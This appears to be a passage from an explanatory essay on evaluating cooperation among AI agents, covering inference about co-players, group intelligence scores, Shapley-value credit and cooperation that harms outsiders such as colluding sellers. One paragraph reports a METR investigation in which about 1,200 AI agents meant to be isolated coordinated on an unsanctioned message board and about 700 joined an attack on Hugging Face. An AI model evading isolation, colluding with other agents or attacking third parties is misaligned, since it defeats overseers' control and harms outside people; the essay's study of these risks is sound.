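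An observer can base the estimate on the co-player's actions. Suppose the observer thinks a co-player is equally likely to be cooperative or selfish, and expects a cooperative one to defect 10% of the time and a selfish one 80%. After a single defection, the observer should think there is a 1 in 9 chance that the co-player is cooperative. But a cooperative co-player that misunderstood the rules might also defect. Baumann acknowledges that an agent with a poor understanding of the environment, or of how its co-player sees it, could mistake cooperation for defection or vice versa.

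Willingness to cooperate is also different from willingness to be exploited. The Cooperative AI Foundation's call for research proposals, *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, gives an agent that always cooperates in prisoner's dilemmas as an example of exploitable altruism, and notes that few people would deploy one. The foundation wants tendencies that lead to mutual benefit even when exploiters are present. By that standard, the joint-reward ranking in the first population is a bad guide to which agent to build, because it puts the unconditional cooperator at the top.

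### Scoring a group as one agent

Some researchers test whole groups. Halmes (2013), in *Measurements of collective machine intelligence*, asks whether a group can be significantly more intelligent than its most intelligent member, and whether it can be less intelligent. Both can happen when a group decides by majority vote. If three agents each answer a question correctly 60% of the time, independently, the majority is right about 65% of the time. If one of them is right 90% of the time and the other two 60%, the majority is right about 79% of the time, so the group would do better to let its best member decide.

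Chmait, Dowe and colleagues (2016), in *Factors of Collective Intelligence*, extended the anytime intelligence test to groups. Their agents move around a grid looking for Good and avoiding Evil. An agent gets a reward of 1 for sharing Good's cell and 1/2 for being next to it, and Evil costs it the same amounts. The group's score in an environment is the mean reward per agent per round:

group score = (total reward of all n agents over T rounds) / (n × T)

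Because the score is an average per member, a group can't raise it merely by being larger. Chmait and colleagues compared lone agents with groups of ten over 1,000 episodes of 50 rounds each. Most of the groups consisted of "local search" agents, which see only the neighbouring cells and move to the one with the highest reward. The uncertainty about where Good and Evil are corresponds to about 100 cells in the smallest grid and 900 in the largest.

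| Agents | About 100 cells | About 900 cells |
|---|---|---|
| One local search agent | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| Ten, leaving signals for one another | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| Ten, following whoever sees the highest reward | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Ten, pooling everything they see | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Ten, imitating an oracle when they see it | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| One oracle, which knows Good's next move | 0.82 | 0.71 |

Every group beat the lone searcher, but the best method depended on the grid. Imitating the oracle worked best in the small grid, where agents often came across the oracle. In the large grid, pooling observations gave each agent about five times the lone searcher's reward. Groups of Q-learning and SARSA agents that shared a single table also outscored lone learners. Adding members helped most groups, though each addition helped less than the one before.

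These results support the claim that groups can do better than isolated individuals, but they provide little evidence about conflicts of interest. Any number of agents can occupy Good's cell and each gets the full reward, so an agent loses nothing by sharing information. When Chmait and colleagues started all the agents next to Good, the local search groups did no better than lone searchers, which suggests that the groups' advantage came from finding Good faster. The imitating group also had help from an oracle whose own rewards didn't count towards the score, so some of its success came from outside the group.

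An average can also hide large differences within a group. In one experiment, Chmait and colleagues arranged the agents in a hierarchy in which information flowed upwards. The agents at the top scored well, but the bottom half of the group had to search alone and scored poorly. When a single agent controlled everyone's moves, the group did about as well as agents searching alone.

Work on people gives another reason to test groups directly. The MIT Center for Collective Intelligence's *Measuring Collective Intelligence* reports a general factor, the "c factor", that helps explain how well a group of people does across many kinds of task. This factor is correlated with the members' average social sensitivity, but not strongly with their average or highest intelligence. Researchers still dispute whether one factor is enough. If the finding holds for machines, testing agents separately would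 poorly predict how well they will work together. Groups of AI agents can now be large enough to study as societies, and *Superminds Test* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses probing agents to evaluate the collective intelligence of one such society.

### Crediting the members

A group's score doesn't show how much each member contributed. A simple way to estimate this is the member's marginal contribution, which is how far the score falls when that member is removed. But this can give two useful members no credit if either could replace the other. Suppose a task needs a porter and a scout, and the group has one porter and two equally good scouts. A group with the porter and at least one scout scores 0.6, and any other group scores 0. Removing either scout leaves the score at 0.6, so each scout's marginal contribution is 0, while the porter's is 0.6.

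The Shapley value corrects this by imagining the group forming one member at a time. It gives each member the average amount by which its arrival raises the score, over all possible orders of arrival:

Shapley value of i = average of ( score with i and everyone before i − score with everyone before i )

Three members can arrive in six orders. The porter completes the team whenever at least one scout is already there, which happens in four of the six orders, so the porter gets 4/6 of 0.6, or 0.4. Each scout completes the team in only one order, when it arrives second, right after the porter, so it gets 1/6 of 0.6, or 0.1. The three values add up to the group's score of 0.6.

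Calculating the values exactly requires a score for every possible subgroup. A group of ten has 1,024 subgroups, counting the empty one, and a group of 70 has more than 10²¹, so a tester with a large group would have to estimate the values by sampling orders of arrival. Many environments also need a fixed number of players, so the tester has to replace an absent member with a standard agent, such as one that acts at random. A member then gets more credit if the standard agent is harmful than if it is merely useless.

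This is more work than necessary for ranking agents that are each tested in the same position. Suppose the standard agent in the ten-round game is a defector. Among cooperators and defectors, it produces a joint reward of 0.35, so the cooperator's marginal contribution is 0.55 − 0.35 = 0.20 and tit-for-tat's is 0.065. Subtracting the same 0.35 from every agent's score doesn't change their ranking. The Shapley value is useful for dividing credit within one particular group. It can't correct a group score that counted the wrong things, since it only divides up the total.

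### When cooperation harms outsiders

A measure of cooperation may use the wrong total if it leaves out people whom the group harms. Dafoe and colleagues observe that pure conflict occurs almost only in two-player games, because when there are three players, some pair can usually cooperate, if only against the third. Their examples of cooperation that most people would want to prevent include students sharing answers in an exam and sellers colluding on prices. They also cite research suggesting that pricing algorithms may make collusion more likely even when companies don't communicate.

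Two sellers can be in a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used above. If both cooperate by keeping prices high, they earn 0.6 each, and if both defect by cutting prices, they earn 0.2 each. Suppose their customers get 1.2 in total when both sellers cut prices and 0.2 when neither does. High prices then give the sellers a higher combined payoff, 1.2 against 0.4, but low prices give the higher total when customers are included, 1.6 against 1.4. A test that included only the two sellers would rank the colluders first, whichever of the usual welfare functions it used.

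Agents can also give something up for their group while the group harms others. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a case from July 2026. About 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest, and about 700 joined an attack on the company Hugging Face.

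The abilities behind good and bad cooperation overlap. Dafoe and colleagues point out that understanding someone helps an agent find a deal both will accept, but also helps it find that person's weaknesses. An agent that can make credible promises can also make credible threats. Coercion isn't always harmful, since the penalties for breaking a legal contract help people cooperate.

They nevertheless propose, as a starting hypothesis, that large and widely shared improvements in cooperative ability tend to be good overall. Cooperation by definition benefits those who take part, and harm to others is a secondary effect. Improvements in coercion should partly cancel out when everyone has them, as when two chess players both train harder. They add that larger and more inclusive forms of cooperation, from single cells to states, seem to have done better in the long run than smaller groups that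 lived by exploiting others.

The hypothesis depends on the improvements being widely shared. If one group becomes much better at cooperating before others do, nothing offsets its advantage, and the outsiders may far outnumber its members. Another objection, to the historical argument, is that many large states grew by conquest. Dafoe and colleagues treat the question of when the hypothesis holds as open.

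A test can at least reveal such harm if its designer includes bystanders, such as the sellers' customers, who receive rewards but have little or no influence on what happens. Counting their rewards in joint welfare would lower the score of a group that profits at their expense, but a large enough gain for the group could still outweigh the bystanders' loss. Reporting the bystanders' average reward separately, alongside what it would have been if the group had not cooperated, would show that loss however much the group gained.
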